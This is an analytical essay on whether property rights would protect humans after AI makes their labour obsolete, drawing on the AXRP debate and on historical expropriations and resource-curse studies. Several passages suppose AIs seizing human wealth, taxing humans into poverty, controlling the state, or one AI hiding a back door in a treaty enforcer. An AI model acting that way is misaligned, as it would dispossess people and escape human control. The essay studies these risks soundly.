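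He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and tried to eliminate private trade. In episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A world war and a civil war caused some of that collapse. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from the people who ran the factories and grew the grain. Output might not fall at all if a government took property only from people who produced nothing.

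Alaska is a weak example for a similar reason. Alaskans produce oil and fish, vote in national elections and have relatives in other states, so they have plenty of leverage apart from other people's fear of a bad precedent. Retired people are a closer parallel. They no longer work, but workers have a selfish reason to keep pensions safe because most expect to grow old. Assadi mentions this parallel but is reluctant to rely on it much, because people also have special norms about the elderly.

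The argument requires AIs to fear that seizing human wealth would endanger their own, and how much fear it requires depends on how much humans own. Suppose humans own 5% of all wealth, and AIs would divide it in proportion to what they already have. An AI would then have 100 units of wealth for every 95 it had before, so it would gain from the seizure unless this raised its chance of losing everything by more than five percentage points. If humans owned only 1%, a rise of more than one point would deter it. People are therefore safer in one respect when they own a smaller share, because there is less to take. But an AI that saw no danger to itself would have a reason to take even the last 1%.

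### Other rules that AIs might prefer

Secure property is a convention that people follow because they expect others to follow it too. AIs could settle on a different convention that left humans out. Assadi considers three such conventions: property for a single dominant AI, property for whoever is superhumanly good at coordinating, and property for AIs alone.

He concedes that his argument fails against a single AI that could run everything by itself, because it would not need other owners' confidence and would have nobody to fear. He thinks this outcome is unlikely because it would probably require a runaway process in which AI improves AI. Whether that happens depends on how many times software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles. Progress can accelerate if the figure is above one, but fizzles out if it is below one. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that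 the figure has recently been above one. But recent progress has also relied on ever more chips and data, whose supply could not grow much during a sudden acceleration, so he puts the chance of a runaway process at 5–10%.

Without one, he expects AIs to enter the economy gradually because their abilities are uneven. When he wrote, at the start of 2026, the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but had trouble booking a flight. AIs with such gaps would work alongside people for years, acquiring property and contracts under human law, and would still depend on that law when human labour became obsolete. Faster AI progress would give AIs less time to become entangled in human institutions, though it would not by itself produce a single dominant AI.

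AIs that could act as a single group would not need property law either, because property law exists to let separate parties cooperate. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would unite them in this way. Even perfectly rational parties struggle to agree when they have secrets they cannot safely reveal, or when they cannot commit to keeping their promises. AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce their treaties, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

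AIs might also coordinate much better than people, though imperfectly. People do not trade with ants, and a superior AI might see no more point in trading with people. Assadi replies that people, unlike ants, can understand an offer. He adds that the property of a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe, even though Amazon's contracts and management systems are far more sophisticated than his, because the same law covers both. He attributes some of the worst expropriations, such as those of the Cherokee and the Tasmanians, to racism or to sudden contact between peoples with no shared law. But the ice cream seller can vote and call the police, so he is a poor comparison for people who have lost their political power as well as their jobs.

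Assadi asks why AIs should separate themselves from humans by reserving property for AIs alone, when mixed groups of humans and AIs could form instead. He thinks this division would become much more natural if people denied all AIs any rights, and he cites slave revolts that ended in the indiscriminate killing of free people. Giving AIs property would make the division less obvious.

### Whether the fear would spread

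The main objection, which AXRP host Daniel Filan put to Assadi, is that AIs could take everything from the owners who produce nothing and leave the productive ones alone. An AI that was still useful would have no reason for alarm.

Assadi answered that useful AIs will not stay useful. If several types of AI work for pay, newer models will eventually make the weakest type obsolete, leaving it in the same position as humans, with savings but no job. If it has helped to establish the rule that owners lose their property when they stop being useful, it will then lose its own savings. On this view, AIs would protect human savings for much the same reason that workers protect retirees' pensions.

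Filan pointed out that this assumes AI progress continues after humans are obsolete. Developers might also upgrade old AIs so that they never became obsolete. Assadi replied that people could perhaps be upgraded too, but Filan thought this would be harder, since nobody designed the human brain to accept improvements. An AI might not care what happened to it after it stopped working, and so would not mind a rule against the idle.

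Even the best AIs, with no fear of obsolescence, might need the goodwill of weaker ones. Suppose the best AIs did 60% of the work and the weaker AIs did 40%. If the best AIs seized human property, the weaker ones might demand higher pay or go on strike. Filan suggested that the best AIs could respond by taking over the others' computers and running copies of themselves. Assadi thought that the weaker AIs might threaten to destroy the computers first. If he is right, the weaker AIs' leverage would protect people, but only until the best AIs could replace the weaker ones cheaply.

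Filan also said that people kill pigs without worrying that they are setting an example for AIs that will one day be stronger than people. Assadi said that most people have never thought about this, while AIs will know for certain that better AIs are coming. Yet Filan's impression was that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on the dangers of AI. Those who eat meat evidently see pigs as different enough from humans that the precedent would not apply to humans.

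Early modern Portugal is a better historical test than Alaska. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer's account of how the Inquisition imprisoned rich merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and took everything they had. Foreign merchants who had lent them money could not get it back, and became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese at all. The Inquisition targeted particular merchants, but the harm spread through credit to people it had not targeted.

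That supports Assadi's belief that expropriation hurts bystanders. But that harm did not save the merchants, because the Inquisition kept the confiscated wealth while others bore the damage to trade. The case also suggests that AIs could limit the damage by repaying every AI that had lent money to humans before seizing the humans' property. Other AIs would then lose nothing directly and might conclude that they were safe.

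### Living on capital

If AIs did respect human property, people without work would have to live on what they owned. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) predict that almost everything will end up belonging to those who are richest when machines become able to work without people, or to their heirs, and in particular to those who save the most. At present machines need workers, so as owners accumulate machines, each machine earns less and wages rise. This has limited how far accumulating capital can increase inequality. Once machines can work without people, that limit disappears and nearly all income goes to owners.

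Many people would start with nothing. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in their homes, and an ordinary house can't be used to make chips or robots. Trammell and Patel expect new AI firms to grow fastest, many of which sell shares only to large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up with rich ones, which has been to import equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive.

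The essay recommends a steep worldwide tax on capital, or on the income from it, to contain this inequality. The tax would help people who own nothing, but it would depend on their political power and not on the security of property. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the analysis rests on an unstated assumption that humans will keep owning the capital. He argues that if AIs can own it too, they will be the best investors and will eventually own nearly all of it, even if nobody steals from a human.

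Suppose humans begin with 99% of all wealth and AIs with 1%. Human wealth grows by 7% a year after living expenses, and AI wealth by 12%. After a century AIs own about half of everything, and after two centuries 99%. Human wealth still grows nearly 870-fold in the first century. Mowshowitz says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth, along with freedom from ageing, in a world where others owned galaxies. Humans can therefore live far better than they did before AI even as their share of wealth falls. The falling share becomes dangerous if AIs bid up the price of land and energy faster than human wealth grows, or if they use their wealth to control the government.

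Legal rights for AIs would also change what humans could own. Trammell and Patel treat AIs as capital, whose earnings go to their owners, but an AI with a right to its own wages would not be anyone's capital. When Filan asked what would be left for humans to own, Assadi suggested land, chip and data companies, and the firms that make AIs. Those firms would have to spend a great deal to train an AI that may then keep its pay. Assadi thinks they would respond by training AIs that want to pay them back, which would give the firms a commercial motive to solve alignment. Filan replied that a company able to do that could train AIs to do whatever it liked, so people would not need property rights to protect them. Assadi answered that early AIs may be easy to align but their successors may drift, and that property law would be needed by then.

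### Who keeps the register

For most purposes, owning a house or a share means that a government or company has recorded the ownership in a database and that somebody will enforce the record. Police remove intruders, courts order debtors to pay, and registrars refuse forged transfers. If AIs did all these jobs, human property would depend on what they chose to record and enforce. Mohseni likewise argued that general rules of property protect people only if whoever enforces them is aligned.

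Mowshowitz collected several criticisms of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared relying on human property law against superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. This comparison doesn't address Assadi's argument that AIs would have a selfish reason to uphold the law. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, has a more specific objection about enforcement. He argues that as humans' share of capital falls towards zero, so does their share of the means of violence, until they can no longer threaten anyone and lose control of the state. Assadi's argument still has to work once AIs control the state.

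AIs in control of a state could use taxes to stop people from living off their property, without abolishing property rights. Suppose a family grows food worth 20 a year on its own land, which is just enough to live on, and an AI-run firm would pay 100 a year to rent that land. The government then taxes all land at 90% of its rental value. The family cannot pay 90 out of a harvest worth 20, and if it rents the land out, it keeps only 10 after tax, half of what it needs to live on. An AI-run firm that owns similar land can afford the same tax, and it gets much of the money's value back if the government spends the revenue on power lines and data networks.

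Inheritance tax could have the same effect, because AIs need not die. A 40% tax at each death would leave a family with 22% of its original fortune after three generations, ignoring growth, while an AI that lasted as long would pay nothing. Governments could also set land-use standards that no farm could meet, or AI managers could stop paying dividends to human shareholders and reinvest all the profits.

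None of these measures would give an AI that owns property reason for alarm. They apply to every owner, are public and predictable, and confiscate nothing. They would also fully meet Hanson's condition that AIs use the same law among themselves as they use with people. AIs' fear that their own property will be taken next protects people much less against taxes and regulations, which every state changes all the time, than against open seizure, which is unusual and frightening.

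Salib and Goldstein asked the reverse question, whether human governments would tax AIs into poverty if AIs could not vote. They thought not, because governments seldom tax foreign companies or non-citizens so heavily. Doing so would destroy the gains from trading with them. Humans who still had valuable work to sell could count on the same restraint from a state run by AIs. But once they had nothing to sell, that state would lose no trade by taxing them into poverty.

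The trading version of the proposal therefore fails when people most need it, unless they can still inflict serious losses on an attacker. Assadi's version could in principle still work if people could neither withdraw nor retaliate. That would require many AIs, none able to manage alone, and all worried enough about their own future, or tied closely enough to human owners, to fear a seizure. Competition among AI developers makes it plausible that no single AI will dominate. It is much less plausible that AIs capable of running the whole economy would be unable to write a tax law that fell mainly on humans.

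## Historical studies of groups that were needed, then not needed

No one can yet observe how AI systems treat people they no longer need, so the nearest evidence comes from minorities whose neighbours once relied on them for a service and later found other ways to get it. Economists have studied several such cases with data on hundreds of towns. Historians have also described peoples whose neighbours became strong enough to take what they had once bought from them, and workers whose employers badly needed them but did not let them leave.

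### Muslim merchants in Indian ports

In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) asked why Hindus and Muslims lived together more peacefully in some Indian towns than in others. Salib and Goldstein cite this study as evidence that trade promotes peace. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated shipping between India and the Middle East. The pilgrimage to Mecca created the world's largest textile market, which non-Muslims could not attend. Hindus in the ports had cloth and spices to sell abroad and needed Muslims to carry them.

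Jha starts from a model in which locals and outsiders meet repeatedly, and each person can produce goods, leave town or attack someone. Outsiders have better prospects elsewhere, so they leave more readily. If the two groups sell the same things, this readiness to leave makes outsiders tempting targets, because an attacker gets their property and also drives away his competitors. If the outsiders instead supply something that locals want and cannot provide themselves, locals lose by driving them away, and only then does the ability to leave protect outsiders in the model.

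For peace to last, the minority's service must also be hard to copy or seize. An attacker can take land or machines, and locals can eventually learn a craft, but nobody could steal or rebuild a trading network based on the pilgrimage. Some of the gains also have to reach the majority, or they will be tempted to take the minority's wealth. In the Indian ports, any Muslim could enter the trade, so competition among merchants kept their prices down.

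To test this, Jha counted Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950, long after Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of the sea routes.

| Towns | Number of towns | Share with at least one riot | Riots per town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval ports | 59 | 10% | 0.14 |
| Natural harbours that did not become medieval ports | 53 | 17% | 0.93 |
| All towns that were not medieval ports | 476 | 42% | 1.12 |

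The medieval ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, and both traits are usually associated with more violence. Jha compared similar towns among the 248 with complete data, allowing for geography and political history. The ports had about a fifth as many riots as the others and were around 25 percentage points less likely to have had any. From 1950 to 1995, they still had about half as many riots as the others.

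Trade in general did not have this effect. Towns on inland trade routes were more prone to riots than other towns. Jha argues this is because Hindus could copy an overland network one stage at a time, whereas merchants could not split an ocean crossing into stages. Towns with Mughal mints, where Hindus and Muslims competed for the court's patronage, also tended to have more riots. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907, under British rule, were no more peaceful than others.

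Muslim traders might have chosen towns that were already friendlier. To check this, Jha looked at inlets in the medieval coastline. Ships needed shelter from monsoon storms, so an inlet made a town more likely to become a port, and there is no obvious reason why it would have made the inhabitants more tolerant. The results point in the same direction as before, but nearly all the estimates for whether a town had any riot are too imprecise to rule out no effect. Another reason for caution is that, before any adjustment, medieval ports were only seven percentage points less likely to have had a riot than harbours that never became ports.

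Human labour would meet Jha's conditions poorly. Developers train AI systems to copy human skills, and a party that controlled the police could seize people's land and savings. Human company may be the hardest service to copy, but an AI might not want it.

### Moneylenders after the Reformation

The Indian study compares towns where a minority was hard to replace with towns where it was not, while *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2016) examines a minority that became easier to replace in some places but not in others. The medieval Church forbade Christians to lend at interest but tolerated Jewish lenders, while guilds kept Jews out of many other trades. In a survey of German Jewish communities between 1350 and 1519, 71% of recorded occupations were in moneylending and insurance.

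The Reformation began in 1517, and by 1546 just over half of the cities in the study had Protestant rulers. Martin Luther objected to interest in principle but made allowances for it in practice, so Protestants could compete with Jewish lenders. In Catholic cities the ban on interest remained, and the Church tightened it.

Becker and Pascali recorded whether each of 1,298 cities had killed or expelled Jews in each century from 1300 to 1700. After the Reformation, the chance of persecution in a given century rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, a large change given that the average chance was 13%. Persecution was becoming rarer overall, but in the sixteenth century it increased in Protestant cities while it declined in Catholic ones.

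Nearly all of this shift came from cities where Jews had been moneylenders before the Reformation. Among those cities that also specialised in trade, the share that persecuted Jews in a given century rose from about 30% to 40% under Protestant rulers, and fell from about 40% to 10% under Catholic ones. Where Jews had not been lenders, the Reformation made almost no difference.

Printed books show a similar change in attitudes. Becker and Pascali trained a text classifier to find anti-Jewish titles among 88,457 books printed between 1450 and 1600. After the Reformation, the share of such titles rose by about 0.3 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, an increase as large as the average share.

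Luther's own hatred of Jews does not easily explain why persecution increased mainly in towns with Jewish lenders. He urged rulers to burn synagogues and expel the Jews altogether, and he did not limit this demand to those towns. Becker and Pascali also compared Lutheran and Calvinist areas. John Calvin was more tolerant of interest than Luther and less openly hostile to Jews, so if preaching had caused the violence, Calvinist areas should have been safer. Persecution generally rose more in Calvinist areas than in Lutheran ones, although the difference is rarely statistically significant.

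The weakest part of the study is its record of who lent money. Sources on a Jewish community are often most detailed for times when something terrible was happening to it, so evidence of lending is more likely to survive from towns where Jews were attacked. Becker and Pascali tried to correct for this by using a town's specialisation in trade to predict whether it had Jewish lenders. This put the extra rise in lending towns at 53 percentage points, compared with 13 from the simpler method, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

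Jews were not safe even where the Church kept Christians out of moneylending. They often paid the local ruler special taxes for protection, which gave him a reason to allow an occasional attack by poorer townspeople, because frightened people would pay more. Rulers also expelled Jewish communities and invited them back a few years later. An AI that needed something from people might likewise keep them alive but still use fear to get better terms.

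### Usefulness in a crisis

The Black Death killed about 40% of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352, and many Christians accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2017), in *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions*, studied 124 cities that had a Jewish community and a known death rate. About half of these cities persecuted their Jews.

Cities where more people died in the Black Death were less likely to persecute Jews. Jedwab and colleagues argue that a disaster makes people look for someone to blame, but also makes the survivors more dependent on anyone who can still provide credit or keep trade going. At the same death rate, persecution was less likely where Jews lent money or served merchants. High mortality could also have left too few people to organise a massacre, but that would not explain why the Jews' economic role mattered.

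Religion also affected the outcome. High mortality protected Jews less in cities near places where people had accused them of murdering Christian children. It also protected them less if the plague had arrived around Easter, when Christians tended to blame Jews for the death of Jesus, and more if it had arrived in Lent, a season of penance. Economic interest does not easily explain this difference in timing, because moneylenders were worth about as much to a town at Easter as in Lent.

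In the Russian Empire, by contrast, being useful seems to have made Jews targets under certain conditions. According to Becker and Pascali, Grosfeld and colleagues found that pogroms broke out when crop failures coincided with political turmoil, and that they occurred in places where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade.

One possible reason is that a town benefits from the loans its lenders will make in future, but can cancel its existing debts by attacking them. A town that owes its lenders 100 and values their future business at 150 does better to leave them alone. If political turmoil makes the future so uncertain that the town values that business at only 60, it gains 40 by driving them out. People who lived on rent, interest and dividends from AI-run firms would be in the lenders' position, except that they might have no future business to offer.

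### Expulsion from England and Spain

England expelled its Jews in 1290, after the crown had used up most of their value as a source of revenue. Medieval English kings treated Jews as their property and taxed them at will. Henry III's taxes in the 1240s and 1250s ruined many of the leading lenders, and in 1275 his son Edward I banned Jews from lending at interest. By 1290, perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 Jews remained in England.

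Edward I could still gain something by expelling the Jews. Landowners resented Jewish lending, partly because courtiers bought the debts cheaply and then took the debtors' land. In the summer of 1290 Parliament granted Edward a tax that raised about £116,000, and the historian Robert Stacey has argued that the expulsion was part of what Edward gave in return. If so, he expelled the Jews as a concession to people whose money he needed more than theirs. A party with no use for people might similarly give them up to please an ally that wanted their land.

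This is a single case with no comparison group, and Edward also had religious motives. He had tried to convert the Jews, and in 1287 he had expelled them from Gascony, which he ruled as duke. The crown had also largely caused the decline in their value by taxing away their capital and then banning their business.

Spain's expulsion of the Jews in 1492 fits Jha's condition about copying more closely. Jha cites historians who argue that earlier conversions, some of them forced, helped cause it. Spanish rulers had relied on educated Jews as administrators. Jews who had converted to Christianity could now do the same work, so the rulers could expel the rest without losing those skills.

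The analogy with AI has limits. Some Jews could escape persecution by converting to Christianity, while humans have no obvious way to become AIs. Christian mobs acted partly from religious hatred, which an AI might never feel. But religion also sometimes restrained people, as when Pope Clement VI condemned the killings of Jews during the Black Death and said they had not caused the plague. An AI could lack both the hatred and the restraint, so we cannot use rates of persecution in medieval cities to estimate how often AI systems would harm people they did not need.

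### When taking became cheaper than buying

Native Americans lost their leverage over settlers in the United States. In the eighteenth century, European powers competed for them as allies and suppliers of furs, so a Native nation that disliked one power's terms could turn to another. That rivalry largely ended east of the Mississippi after Britain and the United States made peace in 1815, and settlers mainly wanted land.

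In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney treated settlers as choosing between buying Native American land and taking it, depending on which cost less. When settlers had to rely on local militias, the people who wanted the land did much of the fighting themselves, so a treaty was often cheaper. A standing army shifted the cost to taxpayers elsewhere and gave officers and officials a career interest in war. Anderson and McChesney counted treaties and battles over the nineteenth century and found that battles became much more common after the 1840s, as the regular army grew, while treaties eventually stopped.

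The pattern fits their argument, but the counts are a rough measure. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871 partly because the House resented the Senate's control over treaties, so the cost of fighting does not fully explain the later absence of treaties. Many earlier treaties resulted from threats or fraud. Railways, gold discoveries and the destruction of the bison herds also changed the balance of power at about the time the army grew.

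The United States removed the Cherokee in the 1830s, before most of that military growth. Assadi uses the removal to argue that expropriation often harms those who carry it out. In his account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt more efficient farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without hardship. Andrew Jackson abandoned this policy because of racist ideology and because the government had too few police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. Other tribes then trusted American promises less, which made later wars worse.

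In an 1803 letter, Jefferson wrote that he hoped influential Native Americans would run up debts at government trading posts and sell land to pay them. Under this policy, trade was a means of getting their land, and it gave them little protection.

The Cherokee case also counts against Assadi's general argument that owners fear any expropriation because they might be next. The Cherokee had done much of what he thinks would keep humans safe among AIs. They had farms, a written constitution, a newspaper and treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. Georgia distributed their land to white citizens by lottery anyway, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave for what is now Oklahoma. Perhaps 4,000 died as a result.

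White Georgians had little reason to fear that the state would take their farms next, because everyone could see that the rule depended on race. The costs that Assadi describes fell mostly on soldiers, taxpayers and other tribes, while Georgians got the land. AIs could draw an equally clear line between themselves and humans.

Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which the British clearly gained by taking everything. Rising seas had isolated the Tasmanians about 12,000 years before Europeans arrived, and their technology was far simpler than the Europeans'. He says the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate, and that they gradually died out.

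Both claims are wrong or misleading. The British settled Tasmania in 1803, and by the 1820s they wanted its grasslands for sheep. In the war that followed, Aboriginal Tasmanians killed more than 200 colonists. In 1830 the governor sent a line of about 2,200 men across the settled districts to drive them out, but the men captured only two people. A government agent, George Augustus Robinson, then persuaded most of the surviving groups to stop fighting, apparently by promising that they could eventually return to their own country. The government moved about 200 of them to Flinders Island, where many died of disease. Descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in Tasmania.

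So even a small people with simple weapons could retaliate enough to make the British negotiate. Once they stopped fighting and left their land, they could no longer make the government keep its promise. In Mohseni's model, promises from an AI whose power is growing raise the same problem.

Assadi concludes from these cases that humans will be safer if AIs develop gradually within human society than if a separate and powerful society of AIs appears suddenly. The Tasmanian case partly supports this. But the Cherokee had dealt with Europeans for well over a century and had adopted many of their laws, so gradual contact is weaker protection than he suggests.

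### Needed but not free to leave

The minorities in the Indian and German studies could at least try to move elsewhere. Where employers can stop workers from leaving, even an urgent need for labour may not improve their treatment. After the Black Death, labour was scarce across Europe. English landowners passed a law in 1351 to hold wages down, but workers could often slip away to an employer who paid more, and wages rose over the following century. In much of eastern Europe, lords were stronger and eventually responded to the scarcity by tying peasants to the land. Historians still dispute how much of this difference the plague explains, but scarcity did not bring workers the same gains everywhere.

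Slavery is the extreme case. In the American South, the price of an enslaved man more than doubled between the mid-1840s and 1860 as demand for cotton grew, and the owners kept the gain. A high price gave an owner a reason to keep his workers alive, as Thompson says a patient AI would have. But planters in the Caribbean sugar colonies, who badly needed labour, could for a long time replace individual workers by buying more people from Africa, and deaths among the enslaved exceeded births.

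In the British West Indies, such workers gained some freedom to refuse when full emancipation came in 1838, but planters still dominated the colonial governments and tried to keep people dependent on the plantations, for example by making it hard for them to buy land. Christian Dippel, Avner Greif and Daniel Trefler followed 14 of these colonies up to 1913 in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (2020).

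When the sugar business declined, planters needed fewer workers, which pushed wages down. But planters also lost some of their power to coerce people, and more workers could live by farming for themselves. Both changes pushed wages up. Dippel, Greif and Trefler found that the upward pressure could outweigh the downward pressure, so workers could be better paid even though employers needed them less. The evidence comes from only 14 colonies, and coercion is difficult to measure, but the result contradicts the idea that people do best when demand for their labour is highest.

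In the earlier example of the person and the firm, this corresponds to a better fallback for the workers. A former slave with a plot of land could turn down a bad offer and still eat. People who lost their jobs to AI would be in a similar position only if they had enough land, energy or income of their own to live on. The planters' decline also freed land that workers could use, whereas a growing AI economy might need more land.

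### Protection that outlasted usefulness

The Indian ports provide the best evidence that a group can remain safe after losing the role that first protected it. By 1901, river silt had made 13 of the medieval ports inaccessible to overseas shipping. In most of Jha's comparisons, these towns were still 20 to 27 percentage points less likely than similar towns to have had a riot. The estimates are rough because they are based on so few towns, but they are close to those for medieval ports as a whole. Continued overseas trade therefore does not seem to explain the peace.

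Jha attributes it to institutions that began in the trading period. In Gujarat and on the Malabar coast, merchant guilds and organisations with members of both religions arranged boycotts and joint petitions when powerful people threatened one group. Muslim merchants also paid for public works, including water projects and Hindu temples. These gifts shared the gains with the majority, and the minority could use boycotts to punish anyone who attacked it.

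The Bohras, a Muslim trading community from Gujarat, still have an organisation of this kind. Their religious leader influences which occupations members take up, and many of them sell goods that caste Hindus traditionally avoided handling. The leader once refused to let a shopkeeper in Mombasa switch from hardware to food. The community also runs clinics that treat outsiders, and it helps people of other religions after disasters. Surat, long a Bohra centre, has a reputation for peace between Hindus and Muslims, while Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles away and with a similar proportion of Muslims, is notorious for riots.

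However, Muslims in these towns had found other ways to complement their neighbours after losing their advantage in shipping. A 2005 survey of 14,820 urban households found that they made up about 18% of the population in districts centred on medieval ports, but close to 40% of the small traders. The study therefore shows that peace can survive the loss of one economic role, but it is much weaker evidence about people with no role at all.

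The protection also weakened over time. Most of the medieval ports in the study had at least one riot between 1850 and 1995, and several had their first after 1980, as religious politics intensified. Local institutions mattered most when state politicians had little electoral reason to protect minorities. During the 2002 violence in Gujarat, medieval ports were 25 percentage points less likely than similar towns to have riots. This suggests that strong local ties can partly make up for an indifferent government.

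After 1492, the Ottoman authorities encouraged Jews expelled from Spain to settle in Salonica because they brought useful trading connections. Jha describes four centuries of largely peaceful coexistence in the city. In 1943, German occupiers deported almost all of its Jews to Auschwitz. The arrangements that had kept the peace could not protect the Jews from occupiers who had taken no part in them and had no interest in preserving them. Customs that people establish with one generation of AI systems might likewise fail to restrain a later generation that never depended on them.

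Assadi notes, as another possible counterexample, that the British did not confiscate all property in India and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But the princes were still useful to the British, who relied on them to govern large areas cheaply and valued their loyalty after the revolt of 1857. A better test came after independence, when the new government absorbed their states and no longer needed them as rulers. In return for giving up power, the princes received annual payments guaranteed by the constitution. Parliament abolished the payments by constitutional amendment in 1971, after about two decades.

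British landowners did better for longer. Medieval lords had held land in return for military service, a condition Parliament formally abolished in 1660. The great families kept their estates for more than two centuries after that, largely because they dominated Parliament. As more people gained the vote, governments introduced heavier taxes on inherited wealth, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block such measures. These taxes and falling farm incomes led many families to sell land. Like the landowners, people without useful work could be secure among AIs if they still controlled the law.

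## Evidence from governments that do not depend on their people's work

British landowners kept their estates for as long as they controlled Parliament. Whether people without useful work could keep control of the law depends partly on why governments serve their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments do so largely because they need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so a government that treats them too badly harms itself.

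No government has yet replaced its citizens with AI, but some have funded themselves with oil money for decades and needed little tax from their people. Political scientists have compared these governments with others, and their results give some idea of how much it matters whether a government needs its people's taxes.

### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

People influence governments openly when they vote, protest or go to court. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have influence because governments need their cooperation, and that this influence is easy to overlook because no government has ever managed without that cooperation. Laws have no effect unless officials apply them, and governments collect most taxes because most people pay without being forced. Even a dictator needs human guards, who may refuse to shoot or may join a coup. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers'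 need for money and soldiers was a main reason why states became more responsive to their subjects.

AI could end each of these needs. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, and machines could do the work of police, soldiers, clerks and eventually judges. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any AI having to seize power. Each step could look sensible to whoever takes it. A tax office saves money by replacing its clerks, and a country that automates its army gains an edge over rivals that don't. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of the profit lobbying against rules that would slow them down.

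In the milder version, people might be richer than before AI, with less crime and better public services. Elections would continue but have less and less effect on what the government did, and people would have no way to keep these gains if the government changed course. In the extreme version, people could no longer secure food, land or basic freedoms.

The argument is hard to test because governments that answer to voters have always needed those voters for other reasons too. Nobody knows how well elections would work without the threat of strikes, tax revolts and disobedient soldiers.

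### From oil money to AI money

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) base their version of the worry on rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their people. Many of these countries have grown more slowly and stayed poorer than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on any government or company that comes to depend on it for income.

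In Drago and Laine's account, firms automate jobs from the bottom of the organisation upwards, until even exceptional talent is no longer worth hiring. Money that once went to wages goes to the owners of AI, chips, energy and land, and governments tax those owners instead of workers. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine would see a shift towards that kind of dependence as a sign that the intelligence curse was taking hold.

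Governments would then gain less by investing in people. Suppose it costs 100 to educate a child, and this raises the child's lifetime earnings by 500. With a tax rate of 30%, the government gets 150 back, so it would pay for the school even if it cared only about revenue. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to 200, the government gets back 60 and loses 40 on every child. Parents might still want a human teacher, but *The Intelligence Curse* points out that wanting one does not provide the money for the teacher's salary. A government that kept investing in people might also fall behind rivals that put the money into AI. As people lost their income, they would have less to bargain with, and rulers could ignore them or take away their rights with little to lose.

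This chain holds even if AI always follows instructions. The stronger party is then whoever gives the instructions, such as a president, a company's executives or its main shareholders. Replacing soldiers with perfectly obedient drones would also remove the protection that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

The doubtful step in this argument is from lost revenue to lost rights. Voters want schools for their children whether or not the treasury profits from educating them, and an elected government has to take that into account. Drago and Laine treat the curse as the default outcome, but the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes the collapse of democratic institutions under AI as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

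### What oil does to political rights

In one of the first statistical studies of the question, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross concluded that oil does hinder democracy. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the hundreds of studies that followed and found strong evidence that income from oil and gas helps authoritarian governments survive. Other minerals do not consistently have this effect. Between 1960 and 2008, no country that began the period under authoritarian rule and had more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and also found that oil is associated with less democracy, though the strength of the link varied between regions.

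The usual explanation is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and buy off opponents. Some of the effect may also come from citizens, who watch a government less closely when it is not spending their money. Ross describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in the Indonesian district of Blora, in which a treatment about taxation led people to monitor officials more, while one about windfall revenue did not. People who lived on a public dividend from AI might likewise watch their government less closely.

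Oil countries may also differ from other countries for reasons unrelated to oil, such as their history or their neighbours. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources. When resource income was higher, democracy tended to be weaker in only eight of them and stronger in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. Their statistical models, which covered up to 163 countries, also showed no tendency for resource income to weaken democracy.

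Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and came to a different conclusion. They objected that a country's own past cannot show what would have happened to it without oil. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but democracy increased more, and faster, in countries without oil. Most of the two centuries also provide little evidence about oil's effects, because as late as 1949 only four countries produced more than $100 worth of oil per person a year, and until the 1970s foreign companies took much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

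Andersen and Ross compared how often countries became democratic before and after this change.

| Minimum yearly oil income per person to count as a producer | Period | Yearly chance of becoming democratic, non-producers | Yearly chance, producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| $100 | 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| $500 | 1940–1980 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| $500 | 1981–2002 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

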